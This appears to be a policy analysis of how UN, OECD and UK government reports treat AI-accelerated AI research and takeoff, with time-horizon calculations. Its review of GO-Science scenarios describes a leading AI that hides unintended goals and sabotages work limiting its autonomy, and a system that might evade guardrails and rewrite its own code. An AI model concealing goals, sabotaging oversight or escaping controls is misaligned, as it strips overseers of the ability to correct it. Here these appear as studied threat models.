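The share of code that AI writes is also a poor guide to how much it speeds up research. Suppose writing code takes 40% of a project's time and AI instantly does three-quarters of it. That removes 30% of the project's time, so by Amdahl's law the project goes at most 1.43 times as fast.

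In the chapter on AI science, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is much less cautious. It writes that the field is advancing towards networks of agents and "ultimately, self-improving systems", with no "may" or "could". It then lists what to expect in three periods:

| Period | What the panel lists |
|---|---|
| Short term | Larger models, widespread use of reasoning models, early agents doing real work |
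| Medium term | Models that reason about cause and effect, coordinated networks of agents, AI combined with robotics, mature tools for interpreting models, established governance |
| Long term | Self-organising and self-improving agents, "exponential acceleration of the technology", AI as an economic actor, convergence with quantum computing and biotechnology |

The list gives no dates for its periods and no probabilities for its entries, so it is hard to test and of little help to planners. "Exponential acceleration" is also ambiguous. It may only mean that current trends will continue, since time horizons already grow exponentially, or it could mean an intelligence explosion. The passage cites only one work, a 2025 foresight project by the AI Alliance Network that drew on more than 270 researchers from 36 countries.

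The panel uses the word "superintelligence" once in the body of its report, in a sentence about how the meaning of "AI" has shifted, and gives the concept no role in its analysis. The advisory body, writing nearly two years earlier about far less capable systems, had treated superintelligence as a possible reason for stronger international powers.

The panel describes a "double shortage" of energy and high-quality data that could slow AI down, and notes that bottlenecks in production and innovation can limit the economic effects of even very capable systems. It also cites a survey of economists, AI researchers and forecasters. The economists' median forecast for growth in US productivity, meaning the output from a given amount of labour and capital, was 1.2% a year by 2030, rising to 1.9–2.0% if AI progress is rapid. Most of the disagreement was about how the economy would absorb a given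 level of AI, and much less was about how far AI would advance. These forecasts suggest that rapid AI progress need not bring explosive economic growth by 2030, but they do not show how fast AI could improve.

Given the panel's mandate, its omission of takeoff probably matters most in the chapter on evidence gaps. The panel gives seven examples of areas where it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including productivity, employment, biological misuse, environmental effects and the AI supply chain. It does not include whether automated AI research would speed up progress, although experts disagree sharply about this and the data are poor, so a government official could finish the report without learning of the disagreement.

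### Why acceleration gets so little space

The panel reports on seven domains, including health, agriculture, child safety and languages, and AI's future trajectory is one topic within one of them. The advisory body had wanted this breadth. It proposed a panel that would examine what AI could do for development as well as its risks, and that could draw on other groups' research to assess those risks. This division of labour makes some sense, because the International AI Safety Report already covers frontier risks in more depth under the same chair.

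Regional membership is a more complicated explanation. According to the panel, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters and China has 15%. For most UN members, frontier AI is built by foreign companies, and the pressing questions are who can use it, in which languages and on what terms. A panel that serves all of these countries has good reason to focus on those questions. The panel's breadth is also part of its appeal. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), a commentary from a Chinese research centre, highlights the report's 40 authors, the five regional groups and the range of fields.

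Experts outside the West seem at least as concerned as Western experts about rapid or uncontrolled AI. In the 2024 survey by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, they were more likely to expect technical change to accelerate and more worried about AI systems taking unintended autonomous actions (an average of 3.28 against 2.95 on a five-point scale). Both groups ranked this risk near the bottom of the list, well below disinformation, so the survey does not show that anyone wanted a report about takeoff. It does suggest that acceleration received limited space more because there were many subjects to cover than because of the authors' nationality.

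A UN report should arguably also give takeoff more space than a national one. The panel points out that most countries lack the expertise to assess frontier models. A country with no AI companies or testing institute would be among the last to notice that progress had sped up, and would have little influence over what happened next. Such a country depends more than the United States or China on a public body to explain the possibility of takeoff in advance.

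### The Geneva dialogue and the next report

The panel wrote its *Preliminary Report* for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum scheduled for 6 and 7 July 2026 in Geneva. Delegates had five days to read it. They could conclude from it that AI agents were improving quickly and that oversight was not keeping up, but it contained little on how to prepare for a sudden change of pace.

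The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's next annual report is due for the second dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to the web page for the panel's *Preliminary Report*. If the trend the panel cites continues, AI systems will by then handle software tasks roughly three to six times as long as those they could handle in July 2026.

The panel can publish thematic briefs between annual reports. In July it named the environment, child safety, the effectiveness of governance, and uses of AI in fields such as finance and law as possible subjects. The list did not include AI R&D automation or loss of control, but the panel had left it open, and by September, after the break-in at Hugging Face, it had published on loss of control.

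## OECD scenarios for AI progress to 2030

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published four scenarios for AI in February 2026. In the slowest, AI in 2030 is much as it was in 2025, and in the fastest, it matches or surpasses people at most cognitive work. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) treats all four as plausible and gives none a probability. It discusses acceleration more directly than the UN's scientific panel does.

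### Authors and experts

Six OECD staff members wrote the paper, and Hamish Hobbs of the OECD's Strategic Foresight Unit drafted it. It is a working paper, with a disclaimer that it does not represent the official views of the OECD or its member countries. Nine national delegations, including those of Brazil, India and the United Kingdom, provided input.

The OECD paper draws on research available up to October 2025, extrapolated trends and interviews with nine experts in computer science and robotics. Eight of the experts worked at universities and the ninth at AISI, so none worked at a frontier AI company. The interviewers asked what AI would reliably achieve by 2030, what it would still be unable to do, and when, if ever, it would exceed human performance on most capabilities with little human input. None of the eight listed questions was about AI doing AI research or the pace of progress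 after AI matched human performance.

The OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures then reviewed the scenarios. Yoshua Bengio was one of the nine interviewees, and members of the International AI Safety Report's writing team discussed the paper with its authors before drawing on it for their 2026 edition. The two documents' agreement that progress could slow, continue or accelerate therefore largely reflects a single analysis.

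### The AI Capability Indicators

Hobbs and colleagues describe each scenario using the OECD's AI Capability Indicators, nine scales that compare AI with human abilities. Two scales measure how well robots handle objects and act on their own. The other seven cover vision, language, memory and learning, creativity, problem solving, social interaction, and metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. On each scale, level 1 represents problems AI solved long ago, and level 5 represents full human equivalence.

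The indicators took five years to develop, and the OECD published them in June 2025 as a trial version. Their main purpose is to help governments think about jobs and education. A later paper, OECD (2026), maps them to occupations. None of the indicators' scales measures how well AI does AI research.

The first ratings describe AI in November 2024. Four abilities were at level 3 and five at level 2. Each rating reflects the best system of any type, so no single system reached all nine levels. For example, AlphaZero, a game-playing program from 2017, reached level 3 for creativity, while language models reached level 2. On problem solving, older rule-based software reached level 2 and language models reached level 1, according to OECD's *From PISA to AI*.

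Good tests exist for language and vision, but ratings for social interaction and creativity rely more on expert judgement. The rule for awarding a level also differs between two OECD papers. *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* requires a system to simulate all aspects of an ability up to that level, whereas *Overview of current AI capabilities* requires most of them. Language models were on the boundary between levels 2 and 3 for language and received a 3 under the second rule, but would presumably have stayed at 2 under the first.

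The ratings also leave out the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek R1, which the OECD planned to assess in an update in early 2026. Hobbs and colleagues started from the original ratings. In their stall scenario, progress stops soon after 2025, but the scores keep AI capabilities at their late 2024 level.

### The four scenarios

Each scenario combines a description, a set of indicator scores and an extrapolation of time horizons. The last column below gives the time horizon for mid-2030, which is the length of software task that AI completes successfully half the time.

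| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Historical parallel | Assumption about time horizons | Software tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Does short, clearly defined tasks with a lot of human support | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 | One more doubling, then a plateau | 4 hours |
| Progress slows | Assists with tasks of hours or days; people review important decisions | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days |
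| Progress continues | Does month-long professional tasks on a computer; people set direction and limits | Moore's law | A doubling every 7 months | 24 days |
| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people in most or all cognitive abilities | Cost of DNA sequencing, 2000–2020 | Each doubling is 10% faster than the last | Over a month |

The days in the last column seem to be 24 hours long. For scientific questions, Hobbs and colleagues convert a horizon of 24.7 hours to one day and define a month as 43,830 minutes, which is a full calendar month, including nights and weekends. In eight-hour working days, the 2 days become 6 and the 24 days become 72, or more than three months of work. The extrapolation for continued progress therefore implies considerably more capable AI than the accompanying text, which refers to tasks that take a person roughly a month.

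#### Stalling and slowing

Progress stalls if current methods hit fundamental limits and nothing as important as the transformer, the design behind modern language models, replaces them. It slows if the methods mature and researchers have already found the easiest improvements. Public caution, government policy or a fall in investment could also cause either outcome.

The main evidence is that scaling may be yielding smaller gains than before. Each generation of OpenAI's GPT models used about 100 times the computing power of the one before, yet users in a public comparison did not prefer GPT-4.5 to an updated version of GPT-4o, which cost a fifteenth as much per word of output. The computing power used for reasoning training was growing about tenfold a year, while the total used for training was growing only fourfold, so reasoning training would catch up with the total as early as 2026.

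GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, however, both scored substantially higher than earlier models on a range of benchmarks. Judging by past rates of innovation, at least some new algorithms are also likely by 2030, and scaling would bring some improvement even if returns were disappointing. As evidence against a slowdown in particular, the OECD paper cites the $736 billion that the five highest-spending American companies were projected to invest in 2025 and 2026.

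The stall scenario is already wrong about the world after 2025. It assumes that the length of software tasks AI can complete will double only once, to about four and a half hours. At the three-month doubling time that Chan and colleagues report, that doubling would have happened by the end of 2025. Progress could still plateau later, and Hobbs and colleagues say that AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then level off.

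#### Continuing

Progress continues if scaling and reasoning training keep improving AI, or if new algorithms arrive as often as in the past. Scaling has produced gains over many orders of magnitude, and the OECD paper and the International AI Safety Report both find that shortages of power, chips or data probably won't stop it before about 2030. But some weaknesses, such as AI's inability to keep learning after its release, may persist despite larger models and new methods.

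#### Accelerating

In the fastest scenario, AI systems score 5 on seven of the scales and 4 on the two physical ones. They learn on the job, work on tasks of any length, and manage complicated relationships with several people at once. Robots still largely lag behind people unless they are built for a particular role.

Two variants describe more capable AI. In the first, called artificial general intelligence (AGI), the physical abilities also reach 5. In the second, superintelligence, AI outperforms the most capable people on most or all tasks, and seven of its scores are listed as ">5". Hobbs and colleagues call both variants speculative but conclude that every variant in the paper is plausible by 2030.

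### What AI R&D automation does in the fastest scenario

The accelerated scenario has three technical drivers: companies continue to scale models and train them to reason, researchers make new breakthroughs, and AI coding assistants contribute increasingly to AI development. Higher investment, rapid adoption or favourable policy could also speed up progress. Hobbs and colleagues do not estimate how much each driver contributes. In their extrapolation, any of the three technical drivers could make the doublings come faster, so the scenario does not depend on AI R&D automation.

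Automation plays a much larger part in the OECD's evidence for the scenario, all of which concerns AI helping to build AI. Software developers already use AI widely, and AI has improved some of the algorithms used in AI systems. One example is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to propose many algorithms, tests them automatically and develops the best ones further. AI also generates data for training models to reason. In future, it might discover new algorithms autonomously or help engineers test their ideas faster.

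The evidence against includes the trial in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, and AI's weakness at solving problems unlike those in its training data. Hobbs and colleagues also mention, in a short paragraph, that a shortage of energy or of computing power for experiments could limit the returns from AI assistance, and that new ideas may become harder to find. They do not weigh these factors, although in economic models of automated research, computing power and the difficulty of finding new ideas largely determine whether progress keeps accelerating or dies out.

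In this scenario, AI mainly assists software engineers. The OECD paper lists research by AI systems as one possible cause of the superintelligence variant, but it does not describe a loop in which each generation of AI speeds up the next. It does not discuss recursive self-improvement or an intelligence explosion by name, whereas the British government has a scenario called "Take-Off".

The paper's annex on inputs lists three uncertainties: whether computing power and data can keep growing, whether algorithms will keep improving, and whether AI will accelerate its own development. The annex discusses only the first two. The main text covers the third in a few paragraphs and concludes that the effect could be "limited or transformative".

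### One ability in all four scenarios

Metacognition and critical thinking has a different score in each scenario, so it is a good example of how the scales work. It covers how well a system monitors its own reasoning, judges what it knows and identifies relevant information. An AI system doing research would need a good deal of this ability, since a person would have to check its work if it could not notice its own mistakes. The OECD gives an example task for each level.

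In the scenario where progress stalls, AI stays at level 2. The example given is an assistant that does a customer's weekly shopping on a limited budget, replaces unavailable products with similar ones and asks the customer only when unsure. AI in this scenario still loses track of what it is doing on longer tasks.

If progress slows, AI reaches level 3 by 2030. At this level, a robot that encounters an unfamiliar door handle looks up how it works or tries different options. In this scenario, AI can also correct its own errors during tasks that take a person hours or days.

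If progress continues, AI reaches Level 4, where it works on ambiguous problems in unfamiliar fields. For example, an assistant doing paperwork has to work out whether it has all the attachments or needs to ask somebody. In this scenario, people set an objective and some limits, and AI does the rest largely by itself.

In the scenario where progress accelerates, AI reaches level 5. It handles trade-offs between goals and resources over long periods, and decides when to delegate a task, improve its own skills or give up. It also pursues broad strategic goals and revises them as circumstances change.

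The example task for level 5 is surprisingly easy, however. An assistant has to find a file whose name refers to an eclipse or something similar, decide how close a match is good enough, and email it to a man called Jason. This seems no harder than the door handle task, and an AI agent that can do hours of software engineering should manage it. A rater who went by the example might be years earlier in awarding level 5 than one who went by the description.

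### Does the paper rank the scenarios?

Hobbs and colleagues write that the evidence is insufficient to rule out any scenario, and that the experts had low confidence in their own predictions. The paper never defines "plausible", so the word could cover a 2% chance as well as a 40% one.

The chapter on plausibility nevertheless comes close to ranking the scenarios. The nine experts interviewed generally expected AI performance in 2030 to match the two middle scenarios. Some also considered the accelerated scenario or superintelligence plausible by then, while others doubted that AI would match people even within decades. Nine people are too few to settle which scenario is most likely, but their central expectation is the most informative thing they said. The executive summary leaves it out and reports only that their views fitted with keeping every scenario open.

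### From the 2023 survey to the 2026 scenarios

The Expert Group on AI Futures, which the OECD announced in July 2023, initially focused more on AI's effects than on its pace. In its first survey, members rated 131 possible risks, benefits and solutions by importance and by how much governments could do about them. At a meeting that September, summarised in OECD (2024), experts pointed out that the survey covered speed less, even though societies would be better able to respond to gradual change. The OECD replied that it would run forecasting exercises focused more on time horizons.

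By June 2024 the group had more than 65 members and a list of 21 benefits, 38 risks and 66 policy options. The summary of that month's meeting, OECD (2024), describes a plan to work with the forecasting company Hypermind to estimate the probability of future benefits and risks. The 2026 paper does address speed, but it reports no results from that work and gives no such probabilities.

In 2024, members disagreed about how much attention to give AGI. Several wanted to examine what would happen if it arrived by 2027, while others thought it already got too much attention. One proposed studying "mediocre futures", in which a few abilities improve dramatically and the rest stay the same. The variants in the 2026 paper reflect both views. They include AGI and superintelligence, as well as "Forgetful AI", which is capable but poor at learning, and "Digital-Only AI", which has very limited physical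 abilities.

### Can the scenarios show a change of pace?

An indicator score describes what AI can do on one date, so measuring speed requires scores from two dates, and detecting a change in speed requires three. A score of 4 in 2030 could follow either a steady climb from level 2 or a standstill until 2029 and then a sudden jump. The levels are also not evenly spaced, so moving up one level a year would not mean constant progress. Because the scales stop at human equivalence, the superintelligence variant's score of ">5" would stay the same throughout a takeoff above that level. The OECD says future versions may cover superhuman abilities.

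The extrapolation of time horizons is better suited to the question, because it contains an explicit assumption about pace. If the first doubling takes 7 months and each one after that takes 90% as long as the last, the time needed for all future doublings is

7 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 7 / (1 − 0.9) = 70 months.

Infinitely many doublings would therefore fit into less than six years, and the curve would become vertical in 2031. No real trend can do that, but the assumption has the same mathematical form as a software intelligence explosion. In the simple model with fixed computing power, a factor of 0.9 corresponds to an r of about 1.2. The comparison is loose because that model measures software quality, while this one measures task length.

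Hobbs and colleagues call the 10% figure "relatively arbitrary" and test alternatives. AI would reach the level of the accelerated scenario in 2027 if each doubling came 30% faster than the last, in 2034 if each came 3% faster, and by 2037 with no acceleration. These dates span a decade, and nobody has measured the actual rate of acceleration.

Acceleration of this kind would also be hard to spot early on. From the paper's figure of 137 minutes, time horizons on software tasks would reach about 25 hours after two years of steady progress and 36 hours on the accelerated path. Ordinary differences between models and tests could hide a gap of that size. The paths diverge more clearly later, but the paper stops its projections at a time horizon of one month because it treats longer horizons as unreliable. The accelerated path reaches that limit around the start of 2029.

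The paper's baseline doubling time of seven months already looks too slow. Chan and colleagues report doublings every three months since 2024. The OECD's fastest scenario, the accelerated path, does not reach that rate until about three years in, so by this measure AI has been improving faster than the scenario projects for those years.

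## UK government scenarios of 2023 and 2026

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises the British government on science, has published two sets of five scenarios for AI in 2030. Its staff wrote the first, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), quickly in 2023 to inform the Bletchley summit, but the report came out only in April 2025. GO-Science published the second, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), in June 2026 with AISI as a partner. In the 2023 scenarios, self-improving AI is a danger that safety measures have so far contained. In one of the 2026 scenarios, automated AI research sharply accelerates progress from 2029.

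### How GO-Science built the scenarios

In 2023, GO-Science began with 27 factors that were very important to AI's future and hard to predict, such as self-improvement, shortages of computing power and the level of global conflict. It grouped them into five "critical uncertainties": capability, access, safety, use and geopolitics. More than 70 experts from universities, companies and government contributed through workshops and reviews.

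For each of the five critical uncertainties, the team described two extreme outcomes for 2030, which gave 32 possible combinations. The team compared every outcome with every other and threw out the combinations that made little sense, which left 13. For example, the experts thought that very capable AI fitted best with a few firms controlling access, since it would probably need a lot of data and computing power. The experts then voted for the five of the 13 that made the most diverse and interesting set.

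Choosing scenarios for their diversity is sensible when testing policies, but it does not show how likely each scenario is. Voters could have chosen a scenario because nothing else on the list resembled it, even if most of them had given it a 3% chance.

The capability axis also combined how capable AI was with whether it could improve itself. It ran from limited AI that was "not self-improving" to an early form of AGI that improved itself and set its own goals. The 32 combinations therefore included no world in which AI reached human level but could not improve itself, although the team restored some of the detail when it wrote the full narratives.

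GO-Science kept most of this framework in 2026. It made job losses a sixth critical uncertainty, moved shortages of data and computing power into the capability category, and rewrote all the evidence. The capability axis now runs from "Constraints slow progress" to "Progress accelerates", so it partly measures pace. Six uncertainties with two outcomes each would give 64 combinations, but the team seems to have revised the earlier scenarios without holding a new vote. Four of the five new scenarios have a clear predecessor. The fifth, "Augmented Growth", is fairly hopeful. The team added it for balance, after deliberately leaving out such futures in 2023.

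Hamish Hobbs, who drafted the OECD's scenarios, was one of the outside experts who reviewed or advised on the 2026 update. The update also cites the OECD paper and the International AI Safety Report, so its similar set of trajectories is not fully independent of theirs.

### Three trajectories to 2030

GO-Science groups the five scenarios of 2026 into three trajectories, according to whether progress has slowed, continued or taken off relative to current trends.

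| Trajectory | Scenarios | AI compared with people | AI's part in AI R&D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowed | Slow Burn, Open Frontier | Better at a minority of cognitive tasks | Speeds it up but does not fully automate it |
| Continued | Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy | Equal to most people at most cognitive tasks | Automates much of it, with diminishing returns |
| Taken off | Take-Off | Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Automates it and sets off rapid improvement |

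AI speeds up AI research in all five scenarios, but the scenarios differ in how much of the research AI takes over and how much progress results.

The slowest scenario of 2026, "Slow Burn", is much faster than "AI Disappoints", the slowest of the five scenarios of 2023. In "AI Disappoints", the AI of 2030 struggles with complex reasoning and usually needs close supervision, and only organisations that have overcome practical obstacles use semi-autonomous agents. In June 2026, GO-Science wrote that AI systems "already operate with high autonomy". "AI Disappoints" had therefore proved too slow within three years, with more than three left until 2030. In "Slow Burn", AI writes nearly all code by 2030, and progress slows only after 2028.

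A slowdown would not rule out a later takeoff. In its outlook to 2040 for the "Slow Burn" scenario, GO-Science suggests that companies would keep looking for designs that depend less on scale, and that a breakthrough might then surprise institutions used to slow progress.

### "Take-Off" and "Transformation Economy"

In "Take-Off", the leading AI systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive work from 2029 onwards. Automated AI R&D triggers "rapid recursive improvements". Larger models, more efficient algorithms and better scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools and carry out plans) also contribute. AI makes decades' worth of scientific breakthroughs in years. GO-Science does not say whether people still take part in the research, so it is unclear whether the scenario meets the strict definition of RSI that AISI adopted five months later.

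Much of the scenario concerns who controls the new systems. The leading American companies have merged into a partnership with the US government, which uses millions of AI "remote workers" to extend its lead. Britain and the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance get limited access to each system some months later, and the public some months after that. China is close behind, and the race leads the Americans to dismiss safety concerns. The leading system acquired unintended goals during training. It hides them and sabotages work that might limit its autonomy.

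"Transformation Economy" starts from similar conditions. From 2029, AI can automate most of what a remote worker does, and it carries out a large part of AI R&D. But the returns diminish because limited computing power and high-quality data increasingly slow progress. Even so, unemployment in Britain reaches the level of a recession, and much of the profit goes to American companies.

Automated research leads to a takeoff in "Take-Off" but to diminishing returns in "Transformation Economy", possibly because computing power and data are scarcer there. In the simple model with fixed computing power, r would then be below 1 in "Transformation Economy" and above 1 in "Take-Off". Another possible explanation is that people still do enough of the research in "Transformation Economy" to limit its speed, consistent with Amdahl's law. GO-Science does not choose between these explanations, but its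 outlook for "Transformation Economy" suggests that the human share matters, because it warns that *complete* automation of AI R&D could suddenly produce systems that vastly outperform experts.

The right warning signs depend on what limits AI progress. If the limit is the remaining human work, officials should watch how much of it AI companies still need, and expect an abrupt change when the last tasks are automated. If the limit is computing power, full automation might change little, and officials would learn more from the supply of chips.

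GO-Science doesn't fully explain how AI research in "Take-Off" gets around these shortages. In the scenario, companies spend billions on synthetic data and pay people to record their screens while doing tasks that AI still does poorly. On computing power, GO-Science says only that shortages place some limits on AI's adoption. In an annex, it assumes that the world's stock of AI chips keeps growing exponentially in scenarios with high adoption, but these include "Transformation Economy", so the assumption doesn't explain why the two scenarios differ.

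GO-Science presents its evidence for the feedback loop in one paragraph of the annex. It writes that frontier developers aim to automate AI R&D and already use AI to speed up important parts of it, with at least one concrete example of a "moderate" breakthrough. Several of the sources are company announcements or news stories about them, including a post on X and a report that AI writes up to 30% of Microsoft's code. GO-Science adds that full automation would probably require AI that can produce original insights and do work whose quality is hard to check. Without those abilities, deciding what to do next would become the bottleneck in a highly automated laboratory.

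The role of automated research appears in the full narrative of "Take-Off" and in an annex, but not in either of the short summaries, which concentrate on misaligned AI, job losses and the arms race. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), a report for public officials, follows the summary closely and does not mention AI R&D. A civil servant who read only the summary or the press coverage would learn that progress might take off without learning why.

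The "Take-Off" scenario doesn't specify a takeoff speed. In it, AI overtakes experts in 2029, but GO-Science gives no date for when AI reaches the human level, so the time between the two could be several months or several years. The economic effects by 2030 are moderate for a scenario of this kind. Growth returns to the levels of the post-war boom, about 3% a year in Britain, and might become unprecedented only in the following decade. This is plausible a year or so into a takeoff, since new drugs still need clinical trials and companies need time to reorganise.

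### Self-improvement in the 2023 scenarios

Of GO-Science's 2023 scenarios, "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge" comes closest to describing a rapid takeoff. Near the end of the decade, a large technology company launches a system that it calls AGI, and the evidence seems to support the claim. The system can work on one task for days or weeks and set its own sub-goals. Convincing evidence shows that it might be capable of rapid self-improvement, but existing safety mechanisms have so far managed this. Some researchers fear that the system could evade its guardrails, run its own training or rewrite its own code, and so begin to develop uncontrollably towards superintelligence.

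In that scenario, AI reached its level through a major design change in 2025 and more computing power and data, and self-improvement has not yet contributed. In "Take-Off", AI research by AI is one of the main reasons for the acceleration. The danger also has a different cause. The researchers of 2023 worry that a system might escape its limits and improve itself against its makers' wishes, whereas the companies of 2026 automate their research on purpose. A safeguard that stops an AI system from editing its own code would help in the first case but do little in the second, where the company wants the system to write its successor's code.

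The 2023 scenarios rested on even less evidence. GO-Science cited RoboCat, a Google DeepMind system for controlling robots that generated its own training data. GO-Science also reported that some experts thought AI that edits its own code could lead to an "intelligence explosion", but that how this might happen was very uncertain. Claims that AI could already improve on human code were disputed.

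In 2023, GO-Science treated an intelligence explosion separately, as a "wildcard" in which an AI system capable of autonomous and recursive self-improvement leads to a superintelligence that exceeds all humans at all tasks. It considered its wildcards possible but not likely by 2030, and suggested that policymakers use them as shocks to test their plans. In 2026, recursive improvement moved from the wildcards to one of the five main scenarios, "Take-Off". The AI in that scenario is somewhat weaker than the wildcard's superintelligence, however, so the move does not show that GO-Science had come to think the wildcard likely.

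In 2023, some experts thought the outcomes of "Knife Edge" were implausible by 2030, while others found the scenario plausible enough to plan for. The 2026 report does not describe a similar disagreement about "Take-Off".

"Take-Off" also incorporates much of a second scenario from 2023, "Unpredictable Advanced AI", in which open-source developers combine several narrow systems into highly capable agents and the big laboratories take a few weeks to catch up. This sudden jump requires neither self-improvement nor enormous computing power. In the web version of the report, GO-Science gives this scenario 5 out of 5 for capability, the same as "Knife Edge". The 2026 set has no equivalent. The open models in "Open Frontier" score 1 for capability, and in "Take-Off" notable developers have stopped releasing open models. A department that uses only the newer set would therefore not test its plans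 against a sudden advance from outside the largest companies.

### What the scenarios assume

Both reports carry a notice that they are not statements of government policy. GO-Science says that estimating the likelihood of each scenario is outside the scope of the 2026 report, and it expects the real future to mix elements of several scenarios or move from one to another. The supporting text does include some judgements about likelihood, such as that systems close to human level are "likely to emerge" in certain strategic domains within the next few years.

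The scenarios assume that the UK government does nothing new in response to AI, so officials can add a policy to each one and ask what would change. "Take-Off" therefore depicts what Britain might face if it failed to act. Other governments do act in the scenarios. In "Take-Off", the US government takes a stake in the leading AI companies' work and the Chinese government nationalises its AI sector. A British policy could matter less there than in "Augmented Growth", where allies have agreed on safety standards.

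GO-Science recommends that departments ask what they would need to measure to know which scenario is approaching. It does not list indicators for "Take-Off", so each department has to work out its own, although few have much expertise in how AI companies do research.

### How the health department used the scenarios

The Department of Health and Social Care adapted the 2026 scenarios to test its plans, and GO-Science includes the exercise as a case study. The department assumed that AI would be highly capable and saw the strategic question as how Britain would deploy, govern and benefit from it. It therefore left out the two scenarios in which progress slows and used only "Augmented Growth", "Transformation Economy" and "Take-Off", extending each further into the future.

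The department then examined what each scenario would mean for patients, staff, the health and care systems, and equality. It interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI sector about whether the scenarios were credible and what effects they might have, and revised the scenarios in response. GO-Science describes these steps but not the department's conclusions.

Using "Take-Off" as the baseline is defensible for a stress test. Very capable AI would probably strain a health service more than modest AI would, so a plan that copes with "Take-Off" may well cope with less. But some plans would fail if AI advanced slowly. For example, a hospital trust that hired fewer radiologists because it expected AI to read most scans by 2030 could be short of staff under "Slow Burn". The baseline also assumes something that GO-Science declined to estimate, and someone who saw only the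 department's version might mistake it for a forecast.

High capability also covers two different situations. In "Augmented Growth", AI is mostly secure and people remain involved in most decisions, while in "Take-Off" the leading system controls critical infrastructure and conceals its aims. The department kept security as an uncertainty, so its exercise could still reflect this difference, but with a single baseline for capability there is little reason to ask how quickly one situation might turn into the other.

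### A doubling every three months or every seven?

GO-Science gives two very different impressions of the current pace of AI progress in its 2026 report. In the introduction, it cites METR's finding that the 50% time horizon for software tasks rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. In an annex, it says the length of tasks AI can complete is doubling about every seven months "across many domains".

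The first pair of figures implies a much faster rate. Twelve hours is 720 minutes, so the horizon grew 180-fold in 23 months:

log₂(720 / 4) ≈ 7.5 doublings

23 months / 7.5 ≈ 3.1 months per doubling

If it had doubled every seven months, the horizon would have reached only 39 minutes by February 2026.

The figures differ mostly because they cover different periods. Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues reached the seven-month estimate in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) by fitting a trend to models released since 2019, and noted that progress might have accelerated since 2024. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) put the possible new rate at one doubling every four months. GO-Science cites both in the annex but leaves out the acceleration. If horizons doubled every seven months from the start of 2019 to March 2024 and every 3.1 months after that,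 the average doubling time since 2019 would by now have fallen to about 5.2 months.

METR also changed its tests in early 2026, adding longer tasks and removing some flawed ones. These changes can affect a model's estimated horizon, which depends partly on the tasks used. METR runs the model about eight times on each task and fits a curve relating its chance of success to the logarithm of the time a skilled person needs, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. The horizon is the human completion time at which the curve crosses 50%. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses the revised estimates. The tenfold yearly growth in its title is equivalent to one doubling every 3.6 months.

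The highest scores are the least certain. The tasks in METR's original set took people between one second and 16 hours, so a 12-hour horizon would have been near the top of the range. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the expanded set as nearly saturated, meaning few tasks were hard enough to show where the best models fail. METR also corrected an error in its modelling.

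However, these problems are too small to explain the gap. If the true horizon in February 2026 was only 6 hours, the doubling time since March 2024 would be 3.5 months, and if it was 24 hours, 2.7 months. Changing the starting point has a similar effect. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes on the older tests, and growth from there to 12 hours in ten months means a doubling every 3.7 months. All of these estimates are close to the three months that Chan and colleagues report and well below seven.

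The annex's phrase "across many domains" also needs qualifying, because the main study covered software and research tasks. METR later looked for similar trends in other areas, including self-driving and computer use by AI agents, but cautioned that the data for many of those tests were less robust.

The discrepancy matters because GO-Science defines its trajectories relative to "current trends". If the doubling time went back from three months to seven, that would count as a slowdown under the introduction's figures but as normal progress under the annex's. This is quite possible. The LessWrong post predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizeable share of the computing budget and companies can no longer scale up reinforcement learning so quickly.

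The doubling time also affects how well the capabilities in the scenarios match their dates. On the "continued" trajectory, AI in 2030 completes tasks that could take an experienced person a month or longer. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, software horizons would reach about 170 hours, a working month, in spring 2028 at the slower rate and early 2027 at the faster one. On the "slowed" trajectory, AI completes software tasks that take a person days, but in "Slow Burn" progress slows only after 2028. By the start of 2028, horizons would already be about three working weeks at the slower rate and more than a year at the faster one.

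This comparison is rough because these horizons cover only software tasks at a 50% success rate, and GO-Science also based its scenarios on other sources and expert judgement. AI could therefore be ahead of the "continued" trajectory in software but behind it in work such as negotiation or long-term planning.

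## What government testing institutes have measured

Government testing institutes give AI models set tasks and record how often they complete them. Britain's AI Security Institute has done this since November 2023, in areas that include software, cyberattacks and biology. It found that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete was doubling about every eight months, and that by February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months. These results show that some skills useful for AI research are improving fast, but they do not directly measure how much AI speeds up that research, most of which takes place inside companies.

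### Breaking AI research into tasks

An institute tests whether AI can do AI research by splitting the work into tasks it can score. In software engineering tasks, a model writes or repairs code. In machine-learning engineering tasks, it trains or improves another model, as in the benchmark on which AI agents beat human experts with a two-hour limit but lost to them with an eight-hour limit. Long autonomous tasks test whether an agent can carry out many steps without help and recover from its own mistakes.

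AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, groups simplified AI R&D under "autonomy skills", along with simplified self-replication (an AI system copying itself to other computers) and more basic skills on which dangerous abilities depend. A later test, which AISI reported in October 2026, was close to real machine-learning engineering. It examined whether coding agents could re-create published biological AI tools from limited information. AISI wanted to find out whether restricting access to such tools works, but rebuilding a system from a paper is also an ordinary part of AI research.

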